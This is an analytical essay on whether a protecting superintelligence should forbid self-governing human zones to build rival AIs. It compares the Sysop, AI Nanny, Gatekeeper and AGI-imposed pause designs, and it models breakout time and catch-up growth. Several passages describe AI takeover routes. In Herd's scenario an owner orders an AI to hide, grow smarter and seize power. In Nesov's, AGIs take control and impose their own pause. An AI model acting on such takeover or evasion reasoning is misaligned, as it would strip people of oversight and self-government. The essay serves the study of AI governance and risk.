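# Should a Guarantor Superintelligence Forbid Protected Human Societies from Building Their Own?

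## Guarantor AI, protected human zones and the proposed ban

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some writers who expect such systems to arrive have proposed that human societies continue to govern themselves in their own territories while a superintelligence keeps them safe from war, conquest and other AIs. Nobody has built such a guardian, but the proposals raise the question of whether it would have to forbid the people it protects to build a superintelligence themselves.

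A hypothetical society of ten million people elects a parliament, runs its own courts and universities, and sets its own taxes. Its territory is a protected zone, meaning that humans govern it and an AI has promised to leave it alone apart from stated exceptions. That promise is the non-interference guarantee. The AI that makes it, protects the society and enforces the terms of the protection is the guarantor. A team at the national university then asks for money and chips to train an advanced AI. The scientists want a system for medical research that answers to their own voters, and they dislike depending for their safety on a machine that no citizen can replace. Parliament approves the budget. The plan threatens nobody, but a system that worked well enough might one day challenge the guarantor or help the country escape its rules, which would make it a rival AI.

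If the guarantor stops the project, it overrides a self-governing people's lawful decision about work inside their own borders. If it lets the project run and misjudges the result, it may lose the power to protect that country and every other zone, including zones whose citizens had no vote on the project.

### What a singleton has to be able to do

A guarantor with no equal would turn the world into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples include a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A government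 of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within its reach. By the same reasoning, a guarantor does not head a singleton while another superintelligence can still threaten it.

Both powers in Bostrom's definition are abilities, and being able to prevent threats does not require banning everything that might produce them. Similarly, police who can disperse any riot do not have to ban public meetings. If the guarantor let the ten million train their system, but monitored the training and could stop it at any time, it would fully retain the first power. A guarantor that announced a ban it could not enforce would lack that power.

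Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in its inhabitants' daily dealings, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security and perhaps performs a few other minimal tasks. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton*, from an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, similarly allows for diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. One possible case is a friendly AI that prevents further unfriendly ones, a rule that would still allow other friendly ones.

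This does not settle the matter in favour of tolerance, because the guarantor must also keep its ability to stop a rival. If a rival could go from harmless to unstoppable between two inspections, the guarantor could keep that ability only by intervening before the danger was visible, and always intervening that early would in effect be a ban. Bostrom, who also warns that a singleton can turn bad, notes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter to its security. Whether a guarantor would have to do this depends on how much warning it gets.

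### Possible rules, from strictest to loosest

The strictest rule would ban all AI research. The scientists could neither train their system nor work on methods that might lead to one. The argument for so broad a ban is that if nobody can tell beforehand which advance will produce a superintelligence, a rule that applies only to the last step may take effect too late. But the broad ban would also restrict teaching and private notes, and the country would lose a good deal of research that endangers no one.

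A capability ceiling would allow research up to a set level. Since capability is hard to measure before a system exists, a ceiling tends to become a limit on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI, usually counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a proposal for states rather than a guarantor, sets two such limits. Signatories would build nothing above a "Moratorium Threshold" and would regulate any developer who exceeds a "Danger Threshold". They would also ban human-level AI, whatever its compute. But a fixed compute limit does not fix capability, because better training data and algorithms keep improving the systems that people can train under it, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A guarantor that wanted to freeze capability in the zone would therefore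 have to keep lowering the limit, which would shrink the scientists' compute allowance even though they had broken no rule.

Permission after inspection would replace the fixed limit with a judgement on each project. Two published proposals for a guardian AI come close to this. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research group Forethought's plan for settlements around other stars, the guardian checks that any new superintelligence is either aligned to it, so that the two pursue compatible ends, or unable to interfere with it. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the guardian either prevents training runs that might create a competitor or audits the resulting systems, and it keeps improving itself so that it can raise the level it considers safe. The choice of test matters a great deal for the ten million,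 because an AI that has to be aligned to the guarantor is hardly the independent system the scientists asked for, while one that only has to be too weak to interfere could still answer to their parliament.

The guarantor could also let the scientists work freely and intervene only when a rival becomes dangerous. This option fits Bostrom's definition most closely, but it depends most on the guarantor's timing and requires a definition of danger. If the guarantor intervenes based on what a system could do, the rule amounts to a capability ceiling with later enforcement. If it intervenes based on what a system actually does, such as trying to disable the guarantor's sensors, it leaves every harmless project alone but responds only after the conflict has begun.

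Under the loosest arrangement, there would be no rule against building a superintelligence, and the non-interference guarantee would cover AI as it covers schools and taxes. A guarantor might accept this if its lead were so great that nothing ten million people could build would matter. It might also accept it if its makers had ranked the zone's freedom above the guarantor's survival, in which case the first successful rival could end the singleton.

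### Breakout time

Intervening at the last moment works only if the guarantor can recognise that moment. The key quantity is breakout time, the time between a detectable start on a rival AI and the point at which the guarantor could no longer stop it.

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear diplomacy. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) defines it as producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile so that, for at least ten years, breakout at its declared plants would have taken a year or more. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council at the time, later explained that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By May 2025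 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

The measure had known gaps. It covered producing the uranium but not turning it into a bomb, which US intelligence in 2015 thought would take about a year, though Iran could have done both at once. It also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, while the US government long thought a secret plant more likely. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association during the negotiations, objected that producing material for one bomb was only part of the path to a weapon, and that negotiators should also consider what he called "effective breakout". An AI version of the measure has the same two weaknesses. Somebody has to decide what counts as too late, and the time is counted from the first visible trace, which may come some time after the work began.

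The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the arithmetic for two rival states that pause their AI programmes. Suppose the leader stands still while the follower cheats. In the simplest version of the model, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that closes each month through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower. A wider gap lengthens T, and faster research or quicker diffusion shortens it. Subtract the time that the leader needs to restart its own programme, and the remainder is what Gan calls the response window: an alarm that comes later than that is useless.

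The time available to detect a violation shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. In Gan's fuller model, compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts a year later, and 5.74 months if it starts after two years, although the capability gap is the same. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

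Suppose the ten million are the follower, the guarantor needs one month to shut a project down, and a secret project leaves no trace for its first three months (both numbers are invented). A catch-up time of 12 months then leaves a breakout time of eight months, and one of 5.74 months leaves less than two. Hospitals and businesses in the zone could shorten the catch-up time that much just by buying more computers.

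Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan fitted the model to other forecasters' judgements of the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. Unlike Gan's leader, a guarantor would not have to stand still, and in the same model a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. But a rival might escape the guarantor's rules, or do serious damage, long before it caught up. Catching up can also matter less than expected, since in one of Gan's runs the follower passes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. The breakout time therefore depends heavily on what the rival would have to achieve. The nuclear analogy offers little help with this, because a bomb is much better defined than a dangerous AI.

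### A moratorium is a different thing

Much of the public argument about stopping superintelligence concerns limits that human governments would place on themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, potentially for decades. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, the treaty's first article prohibits signatories from developing or deploying a superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards one. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The strongest parties to such plans accept the limit they ask of others, whereas a guarantor would itself be a superintelligence while forbidding humans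 to build one.

Most proposals for a moratorium also envisage an end, Finke notes, and governments are likely to want one because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, together with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories would get about that much warning if an outsider started to catch up. A protected zone has no right to withdraw unless the guarantor's terms include one.

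The two arrangements do overlap. MIRI's treaty would acknowledge that, once other methods had failed, states have a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. A country that never signed would experience that as a ban from outside. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, goes further and expresses the hope that the first people to control a superhuman AI will declare a global moratorium and use the AI to enforce it. Anyone outside that small group would then be in much the same position as the ten million.

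### Three questions and the evidence for them

The scientists' request raises three questions. The first is whether the guarantor needs the ban to do its job, or whether inspection or a late intervention would be enough. The second is whether a people under the ban still governs itself, which is usually judged by self-determination, a people's right to decide its political status and its economic, social and cultural development. The third is whether a guarantor could enforce the ban, and how much it would have to watch to do so. A ban might be necessary but unjust, or fair but unenforceable. The answers also affect one another, because a guarantor that sees little has to act early. Poor monitoring therefore pushes it towards stricter rules, but the strictest rule, a ban on research, gives it the most to monitor.

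No superintelligence protects a human society, so nobody has seen a rival emerge under a guarantor or a protected people resist a ban. The evidence comes from related subjects, and each kind has a weakness. Scenario writers choose how their stories end. Strategic models such as Gan's derive exact results from assumptions that nobody has measured. Law and political philosophy developed to deal with humans' power over other humans. The states that once kept a technology from another people had limited knowledge and faced rivals, while a guarantor might have neither constraint. Research on monitoring deals with today's chips and data centres, and surveys and official statements record opinions about something nobody has yet encountered.

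Forethought's plan depends heavily on assumptions that cannot yet be checked. It calls for a guardian in every inhabited star system to enforce a narrow code with complete reliability, which Forethought concedes is out of reach today. Forethought also grants that the arrangement may be incompatible with some conceptions of self-determination. Without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce that code and nothing else, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.

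## Scenarios in which a guardian AI forbids rivals

Since at least 2001, before Forethought described its guardian, writers on AI have described protective machines with some rule against rivals. Four of their designs differ in how much the machine forbids, how closely it watches, and whether anyone can end the rule. The university scientists in the country of ten million would get a different answer under each.

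### One operating system for the Solar System

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) describes how one might design an AI that reliably benefits people. Late in the work, he predicts that once such an AI had far outgrown its makers, it would probably make itself the "Sysop" (short for system operator), a single underlying operating system for the Solar System and later for all the space humans settle. People would act on the physical world through it, much as a program reaches a computer's disk through the operating system.

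Yudkowsky came to this through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans are software minds living in "polises", machines that each hold trillions of citizens or more. Everyone lives in peace, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why, since one aggressor is enough to start a war. If attack beats defence at the limit of technology, a long enough series of new superintelligences will eventually include an aggressor. If defence is stronger, the rulers of a sealed polis could create countless conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis" problem. Protected zones face the same problem, because a non-interference guarantee without exceptions would shelter the torturers.

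The Sysop is meant to prevent both outcomes. Communities might run their own virtual operating systems on top of it, which Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins", but the Sysop would step in if anyone used one to create and abuse another sentient being. The Sysop might become invisible to a person who hated interference. He could do anything he liked with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

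His examples of forbidden acts are all attacks or abuse. By that standard, the university scientists could probably train their medical system and keep improving it. The Sysop might still stop them for a reason unrelated to rivalry, since it would also prevent a person from using a home computer to create an AI that somebody could torment.

A rule this mild depends on the Sysop being present everywhere. If every operation on matter passes through it, the Sysop does not have to guess when a secret project began or how much time remains, so breakout time hardly matters. A guarantor that only watched from outside could not safely adopt the same rule.

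The Sysop would be present even among people who want nothing to do with it. Yudkowsky wondered whether Earth would become a refuge for "pedestrians", people who choose to stay within human limits and twentieth-century technology. He wrote that this would happen only if people wanted it, and that Earth is such a tiny part of the Solar System's mass that leaving it to them seemed fair if at least the same fraction of humanity stayed. The Sysop would remain on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", to ensure that nobody launched a hell polis or tried to assimilate the other refugees.

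The arrangement is intrusive from the start. The AI sweeps the planet with nanobots, or whatever finer machinery physics allows, and then offers each living person a choice between staying and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. A footnote also proposes restricting the creation of new minds. A person might have to hand over a minimum allotment of matter, energy or computing power before creating a new citizen, so that nobody could become poor by making copies of themselves.

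Yudkowsky set no limit on how long the Sysop would stay in place. He also insisted that the programmers do not get to decide whether the scenario is a good idea, because that depends on its predicted outcome. If someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. Only the AI could therefore lift the rule, by changing its view of the facts.

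His list of factual statements that would lead a friendly AI to leave many independent civilisations instead is broad. It includes "No one entity can be trusted with power", but also the claim that imposing any one underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable. A critic could fairly reply that the second claim is not about outcomes, so no evidence would settle it. A people that rejected the Sysop on principle would then have no evidence to offer that could change the AI's decision.

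### A nanny for two hundred years

The Sysop scenario requires an AI's makers to get its values right before it becomes unstoppable. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that nobody had any idea how to do this, and suggested building a weaker machine to give people time to work it out.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful worldwide surveillance, both online and physical, and would control a huge force of robots as well as factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its own goals, from rapidly raising its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods.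 It would also have to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

The Nanny's prohibition is much wider than the Sysop's, because it can cover technologies that hurt nobody. A purely medical AI could be forbidden if it weakened the Nanny's control, and so could an encryption method that blocked the Nanny's surveillance. The safeguard about majorities would do little to protect a country of ten million people, who are far from a majority of humankind.

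Yet the Nanny could not ban research towards superintelligence outright. It has to hand over to a more intelligent AI and may not rapidly become one itself, so somebody else has to build the successor. Goertzel expected two centuries of research and development under its protection. Of the four designs, only this one gives the scientists a lawful way to replace the guardian, because their own system could in principle be the successor. Goertzel plainly wanted a benign successor, but his mandate requires only a more intelligent one, so a guardian that followed the wording would have to give way to any more intelligent AI when the deadline came.

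Goertzel's case has five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor the world's technology and prevent dangerous events.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of starting a good singularity, meaning a runaway growth in intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a better one.
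5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

He described the last as a value judgement and the others as empirical claims that were likely but not certain. The time limit comes entirely from the value judgement. Without it, the other four would support a permanent Nanny, a possibility Goertzel (2012) accepts in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*. The machine in that article may delay the singularity until people know how to bring it about well, or it may forestall it "eternally".

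Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a Nanny is comparatively easy to build. Goertzel compares it with a perfected benevolent AI, but the philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his work, that an ordinary AI of the same intelligence must be much easier to build than a Nanny. By the time someone builds a Nanny at level n, he wrote, an ordinary system will probably exist at level n + 1, making the Nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that governments could coordinate one. He also warned that if a single rogue project broke away before the Nanny was ready, the world might be worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

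LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry reports a different objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If so, a Nanny would gain very little time, because anyone able to build one could nearly build the friendly superintelligence itself. Goertzel had already answered a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be harder to build. He wrote that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself to become vastly more intelligent poses thorny philosophical problems, whereas a Nanny that stays roughly as it is needs only very difficult engineering. That removes part of the difficulty, but the Nanny would still need the right goals to begin with, and Goertzel conceded that specifying them precisely was a tough problem with no perfect solution.

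Another critic asked how the Nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself in time to "nip it in the bud". Goertzel replied that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and asked readers to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. That supervisor could probably tell that the chimps were up to something, but would be at a disadvantage once they had built a mind smarter than the supervisor's own. The reply therefore works only if the Nanny always acts before a project is finished. Its inhibition against rapid self-improvement would prevent it from keeping its lead by making itself smarter. It would face the same difficulty at the end of its term, when it would have to judge a successor that is by definition smarter than it is.

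The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this argument mainly concerned AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none unless somebody got past its defences or it met alien minds. If he was right, the ban on rivals also protects people from the Nanny, because a guardian that had to compete might start seeking resources and power as Omohundro predicted. A single failure of enforcement could then end both the zones' protection and the Nanny's good behaviour.

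Goertzel acknowledged that people would keep little control. Installing the Nanny would require either one party to act without anyone's permission or powerful governments to cooperate more than they did in 2011. He admitted that its developers might secretly program it to obey only them, and thought an open, international and democratic process would reduce that risk. People could tell the Nanny that it had misinterpreted its goals, and it would have a duty to keep an open mind, but he granted that it might misinterpret that duty too. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

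He was also inconsistent about the time limit. A duty to cede control within 200 years would allow an early handover, but he agreed with a critic that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommended patience. If the problem was still unsolved after 200 years, he suggested launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more, an arrangement that could be repeated indefinitely.

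### The Gatekeeper and the surveillance state

Goertzel wanted the rule to end eventually. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures, including one in which a guardian AI exists only to enforce the ban. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Ariel Conn's 2017 summary for the Future of Life Institute, defines this "Gatekeeper" as a superintelligence with the goal of interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one. Human-machine cyborgs and helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence abound, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

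The Gatekeeper's prohibition is narrow, yet humans lose a lot by it. This may be partly because some technologies are beyond what humans can develop unaided, and the Gatekeeper forbids the AIs that could develop them. It could presumably invent these technologies itself and hand them over, but that would be more interference than its goal requires. Much of the loss therefore comes from its restraint, the same feature that makes it attractive to a self-governing people. Tegmark's list also includes a "Protector God", which maximises human happiness by intervening only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and which hides so well that many doubt its existence. Such a guardian would help people more, but it would arrange their lives without telling them.

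The Gatekeeper aims only to prevent another superintelligence, yet the machines in this future stay below human level. Conn does not give a reason, but an obvious one is that an AI as capable as a human researcher could help build a better AI, so a cautious guardian would set the limit well below superintelligence. Interfering "as little as necessary" can therefore still mean a strict limit on AI, and the ten million's university could have laboratory robots but no AI scientist.

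A Gatekeeper that rarely interferes may still need to watch closely, because the less often it acts, the more precisely it must know which projects are dangerous. That could require more surveillance than a cruder ban would. Conn mentions no time limit on the rule and no way to end it. The Sysop would step aside if it learned that its reasons were mistaken, but a machine whose goal is the ban itself has no such reasons, so it would enforce the ban even if shown proof that a second superintelligence would be harmless.

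In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state also ends progress towards superintelligence, by permanently banning certain kinds of AI research. This ban is broader than the Gatekeeper's, which stops only the creation of a superintelligence. That makes sense because officials would see less than a superintelligence and so have to act earlier. Officials also have ambitions, enemies and relatives, and if they read every scientist's notes, they can use them for purposes unrelated to AI. If the Gatekeeper's goal is as simple as Conn describes, it would use the notes only for its one task.

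On the other hand, people can vote out, bribe, persuade or overthrow a government, so it is much harder to claim that a ban will be permanent when a state imposes it than when a machine that nobody can defeat does. People might well suffer more under the human ban while it lasted but have a better chance of ending it.

### A pause that AIs impose themselves

In the three designs described so far, people deliberately build an AI to look after them. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), suggests that a ban could arise without such a plan. The actors in his scenario are the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that can keep developing technology, up to and including superintelligence, without essential human input.

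Nesov argues that these AGIs could transform the world without being much cleverer than the cleverest humans, because they think faster, can learn many things in parallel and merge the results into one mind, and can easily copy themselves. As they become smarter and saner than people, they might also take more seriously the problem of aligning a superintelligence with the interests of anyone weaker than it, including themselves. If the problem is really hard, solving it would take them a long time even with these advantages. Meanwhile, companies would keep making more capable AGIs, and society would keep handing control to the AGIs. At some point, influential factions of AGIs may be strong enough to establish a lasting pause on developing still more capable systems whose alignment is unclear.

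Nesov's pause resembles a moratorium in that the enforcers accept the limit too. They could not use a secret superintelligence to enforce it without running the risk they wanted to avoid. So they would have no overwhelming advantage over humans with their own AGIs, which Nesov expects could lead to conflict. He thinks the AGIs' speed and numbers would favour them, even while people kept giving up control voluntarily.

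In this scenario, nobody would have promised the ten million a protected zone. The AGIs would stop the university's project if it aimed beyond the existing level, regardless of who had voted for it, and would lift the rule once they knew how to build a superintelligence safely. Nesov guesses that this might happen decades after superintelligence first became possible. The pause might also never happen, either because alignment turned out to be easy and the AGIs went ahead at once, or because a reckless company built a superintelligence before anyone could coordinate. He thinks that with or without a pause, humanity would end up under superintelligent governance if it survived, probably with a small share of the available resources. His title calls this "permanent disempowerment".

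A commenter on the post thought the pause unlikely because it assumes that AGIs have a sense of self and are committed to their present values over the possibly better values of smarter successors. The commenter wrote that many humans are like that but nothing shows that AIs will be, and expected any real AGI to favour acceleration. Nesov's argument can work without the sense of self, since an AGI with any goal has some reason to worry about a more powerful system with a different one. But the argument does require AGIs to care more about their current goals than about having a smarter successor, and abstract reasoning about AGIs can't establish that.

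### How the four compare

| Design | What it forbids | What it allows | How it watches | How long it lasts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Attacks and the abuse of sentient beings | Nearly everything else | Acts on matter pass through it | As long as its reasons hold | The Sysop |
| AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its tasks | Research towards a successor | Worldwide surveillance | 200 years, with possible renewal | The Nanny, by handing over |
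| Gatekeeper | Another superintelligence | Slightly subhuman robots, cyborgs | Not specified | Forever | Nobody |
| AGI-imposed pause | More capable AIs of unclear alignment | Existing AGIs, work on alignment | Not specified | Perhaps decades | The AGIs |

Among three of the four, the weaker the guardian, the more it has to forbid. The Sysop controls matter, so it can wait until somebody aims the laser. The Nanny and Nesov's AGIs are only moderately ahead of the people they restrain, so they have to stop a technology while it is still harmless. The Gatekeeper is the exception, because it has a superintelligence's lead and still imposes a strict, endless ban. Its makers gave it the ban as a goal instead of a purpose that a ban might serve. A guarantor's strictness therefore depends on what its makers asked for as well as on its strength.

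The Sysop is the most useful of the four scenarios for deciding whether a guarantor must forbid rivals. It shows that a guardian could consistently protect people without a general ban on powerful AI. The drawback is that the machine would be present in every piece of matter, including on the planet set aside for people who wanted to avoid it.

Working through a scenario in detail shows where a design's parts conflict, as when the Nanny has to judge a successor beyond its own understanding. It also reveals drawbacks that a one-line description hides, such as the hell polis, which emerges after a page or two of thinking through Egan's peaceful, impregnable communities. Chalmers needed no data about superintelligence to see that an ordinary AI might overtake the Nanny before it was finished. Anyone who disagrees with such reasoning can look for the faulty step.

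Describing a scenario does not show how probable it is. Added detail makes it easier to picture, but each further detail that has to come true can only lower its probability. Several writers arrived at some form of ban, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were not working independently. Goertzel wrote a glowing endorsement for the front of Yudkowsky's 2001 work, and ten years later he presented the Nanny as a more practical alternative to Yudkowsky's proposals.

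Yudkowsky doubted that a future of many communities on top of a Sysop was strange enough to be real, and he allowed that all his speculations might be as wrong as the best ones of a thousand years earlier. His argument that something like a Sysop was needed to prevent conquest depended on whether attack beats defence at the limit of technology, which he wrote could go either way.

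## Whether a stable singleton needs the ban: strategic arguments and models

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky's case for a single protective AI depends largely on a thought experiment about a world without one. Each new AI that passes the human level becomes the operating system of its own polis, so that everyone can choose a definition of friendliness and live under it. Most of these AIs are good. Occasionally one is an "evil solipsist", which presumably keeps to itself and does as it likes with whoever is inside its polis. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it consumes everyone in the Solar System who is not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compared launching one AI after another to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up.

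If every launch has the same chance p of producing an aggressor, and no launch affects another, then n launches include at least one aggressor with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, the probability is 63% after 100 launches and 95% after 300. Cutting p to 0.1% only delays this, because the probability still reaches 95% after about 3,000 launches.

The formula shows why a guarantor might refuse a request that looks harmless. By itself, the university's project in the country of ten million carries a 1% risk, which the guarantor might well accept for the sake of self-government. But if 300 zones made the same request and the guarantor judged each one separately, it would approve them all and almost certainly face at least one aggressor.

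The result depends on three assumptions, and one of them, independence, is doubtful. Developers copy one another's methods, so their mistakes would tend to cluster. If a hundred AIs shared one design, either all of them would be aggressors or none would. The chance of meeting any would fall from 63% to 1%, but if any came, all hundred would arrive together. The average number of aggressors is one in both cases.

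The probability p does not have to stay constant. If it starts at 1% and each launch is 5% less risky than the one before, the chance of ever meeting an aggressor levels off at about 18%, however many AIs follow. But p could rise as the technology gets cheaper and reaches careless or malicious builders. Nobody has measured p, and the 1% is only an illustration.

The argument also depends on the aggressor winning. If only one aggressor in ten succeeded, the chance of disaster would be 9.5% after 100 launches and 26% after 300. In the thought experiment nobody watches over the polises, but the university's AI would start out under a guarantor far stronger than itself. Even so, with any fixed chance of success above zero, disaster becomes nearly certain over enough launches, so the guarantor's lead helps in the long run only if it keeps pushing that chance towards zero.

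The guarantor's own launch could have produced a bad guardian, and a ban would make that guardian permanent. If its makers ran the same 1% risk as everyone else, a ban leaves a 1% chance of a permanently bad guardian, while letting a hundred zones launch creates a 63% chance of at least one aggressor. On those numbers, the ban is much safer. But the first superintelligence may be riskier than later ones, because its makers may have been racing, while later builders could work slowly under its protection. If the first launch carries a 20% risk and each later one 0.1%, a hundred later launches carry a combined risk of only 9.5%, and most of the danger comes from the guardian that the ban would make permanent.

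Even that is not a decisive argument for allowing rivals. A guarantor that was itself an aggressor would crush them whatever its terms. Permission to build a rival helps only if the guarantor keeps its promises but serves people badly, for example because it faithfully follows poor instructions. In that case, a ban would leave people without the means to replace it.

Yudkowsky was less worried about power in the hands of the first AI. He thought evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power that other minds need not share, so a friendly AI had no good reason to delay becoming as powerful as it could. He called this conclusion "strictly contingent" on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power. Anyone who doubts that claim has more reason to want the first AI to be replaceable.

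### Obedient AIs and their owners

Making AIs safer would lower p only if the danger came from the AIs themselves. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how disaster could follow even if every AI does what its owner wants. Herd expects the first AIs of roughly human ability to follow orders, because people who run AI projects like power and obedience seems easier to build than good values. He argues that unless someone stops these systems from spreading, more and more people will own one that can improve itself, and eventually an owner will tell an AI to hide, grow more intelligent and take over.

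Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, and there is no second round in which to punish an attacker. The first to attack probably wins, since explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to prevent. He adds that the worst owner is likely to move first, because decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the outcome depends on the most ruthless owner rather than the average one.

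Herd considers a remedy called a pivotal act, a decisive step that prevents anyone else from building such an AI. He originally doubted that anyone would attempt one, because an AI only somewhat smarter than people would have to sabotage other projects through their software and then monitor everybody. That plan might fail or escalate to nuclear war. After discussing the essay with readers, he concluded that the first groups to control such AIs would probably try anyway.

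One reader saw a contradiction, because if the first attack wins, it is itself a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be so hard. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, and that the person who carries it out may be the worst candidate. His reply holds up, but it also means that the power to stop all rivals is dangerous in itself. A guarantor is the lasting result of someone's pivotal act, and Herd's argument gives no assurance that a good person carried it out.

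Herd also considered how several AIs might coexist. A few owners with similar values could jointly prevent further spread, and a loose coalition of AIs could watch everyone, perhaps through an encrypted system that preserved privacy, though he did not know whether one was possible. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, but with only nine participants. He thought a handful of superintelligences under different governments could survive for a while, though not indefinitely unless they found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

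For the ten million, this means inspecting the AI would not be enough. Even if an inspector established that the system obeys parliament and has no goals of its own, a later parliament, or a general who had overthrown parliament, could give the same obedient system different orders. To rule that out, the guarantor would have to judge the country's future politics as well as its software, and a ban would be a much simpler rule to apply.

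### A million-to-one lead

Herd's world has no guarantor in it. Where one exists, it might tolerate a rival that could never catch up, so the rate at which the rival grows matters a great deal. Suppose that the guarantor starts with a million times the resources of the university's AI, where resources means everything that adds to its power, from chips to robots. The guarantor doubles its resources every year and the rival doubles every month. (All three numbers are invented.) If L is the initial lead and d_g and d_r are the doubling times of the guarantor and the rival, the rival draws level after

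T = log₂(L) / (1/d_r − 1/d_g).

A millionfold lead is about 19.9 doublings. If the rival doubles every month and the guarantor every year, the rival gains eleven-twelfths of a doubling each month and reaches parity after about 22 months. In this example, slowing the rival protects the guarantor more than enlarging its lead. A lead a thousand times larger would delay parity to about 33 months, while a rival that took two months to double would need about 48.

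A small country could hardly sustain this kind of growth. To catch up, the rival would have to multiply its resources about 3.5 million times. If it began with a one-megawatt data centre and its electricity use grew in proportion, it would need 3.5 million megawatts, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations today. Better algorithms would reduce the electricity needed, but they would have to improve enormously to bring it down to what a small country could supply.

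If the matter and energy inside the zone cap the rival's growth, the rival never catches up. For example, if the country can support a thousandfold increase, the rival reaches that limit after about ten months, when the guarantor is still almost 1,800 times stronger, and the lead widens from then on. A guarantor in this position could let the scientists build whatever they liked, provided it controlled what crossed the border. Imported electricity and chips would raise the cap, as would computing that the scientists rented abroad.

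Without a cap, the guarantor has to act in time. The earlier example had a project that leaves no trace for three months and a guarantor that needs one month to shut it down. With parity at 22 months, that leaves almost 18 months to spare. But a rival may become unstoppable, or able to do intolerable harm, long before parity:

| Rival's share of the guarantor's resources when it becomes too dangerous | Months to reach that share | Months to spare |
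|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| 1% | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.9 | 6.9 |
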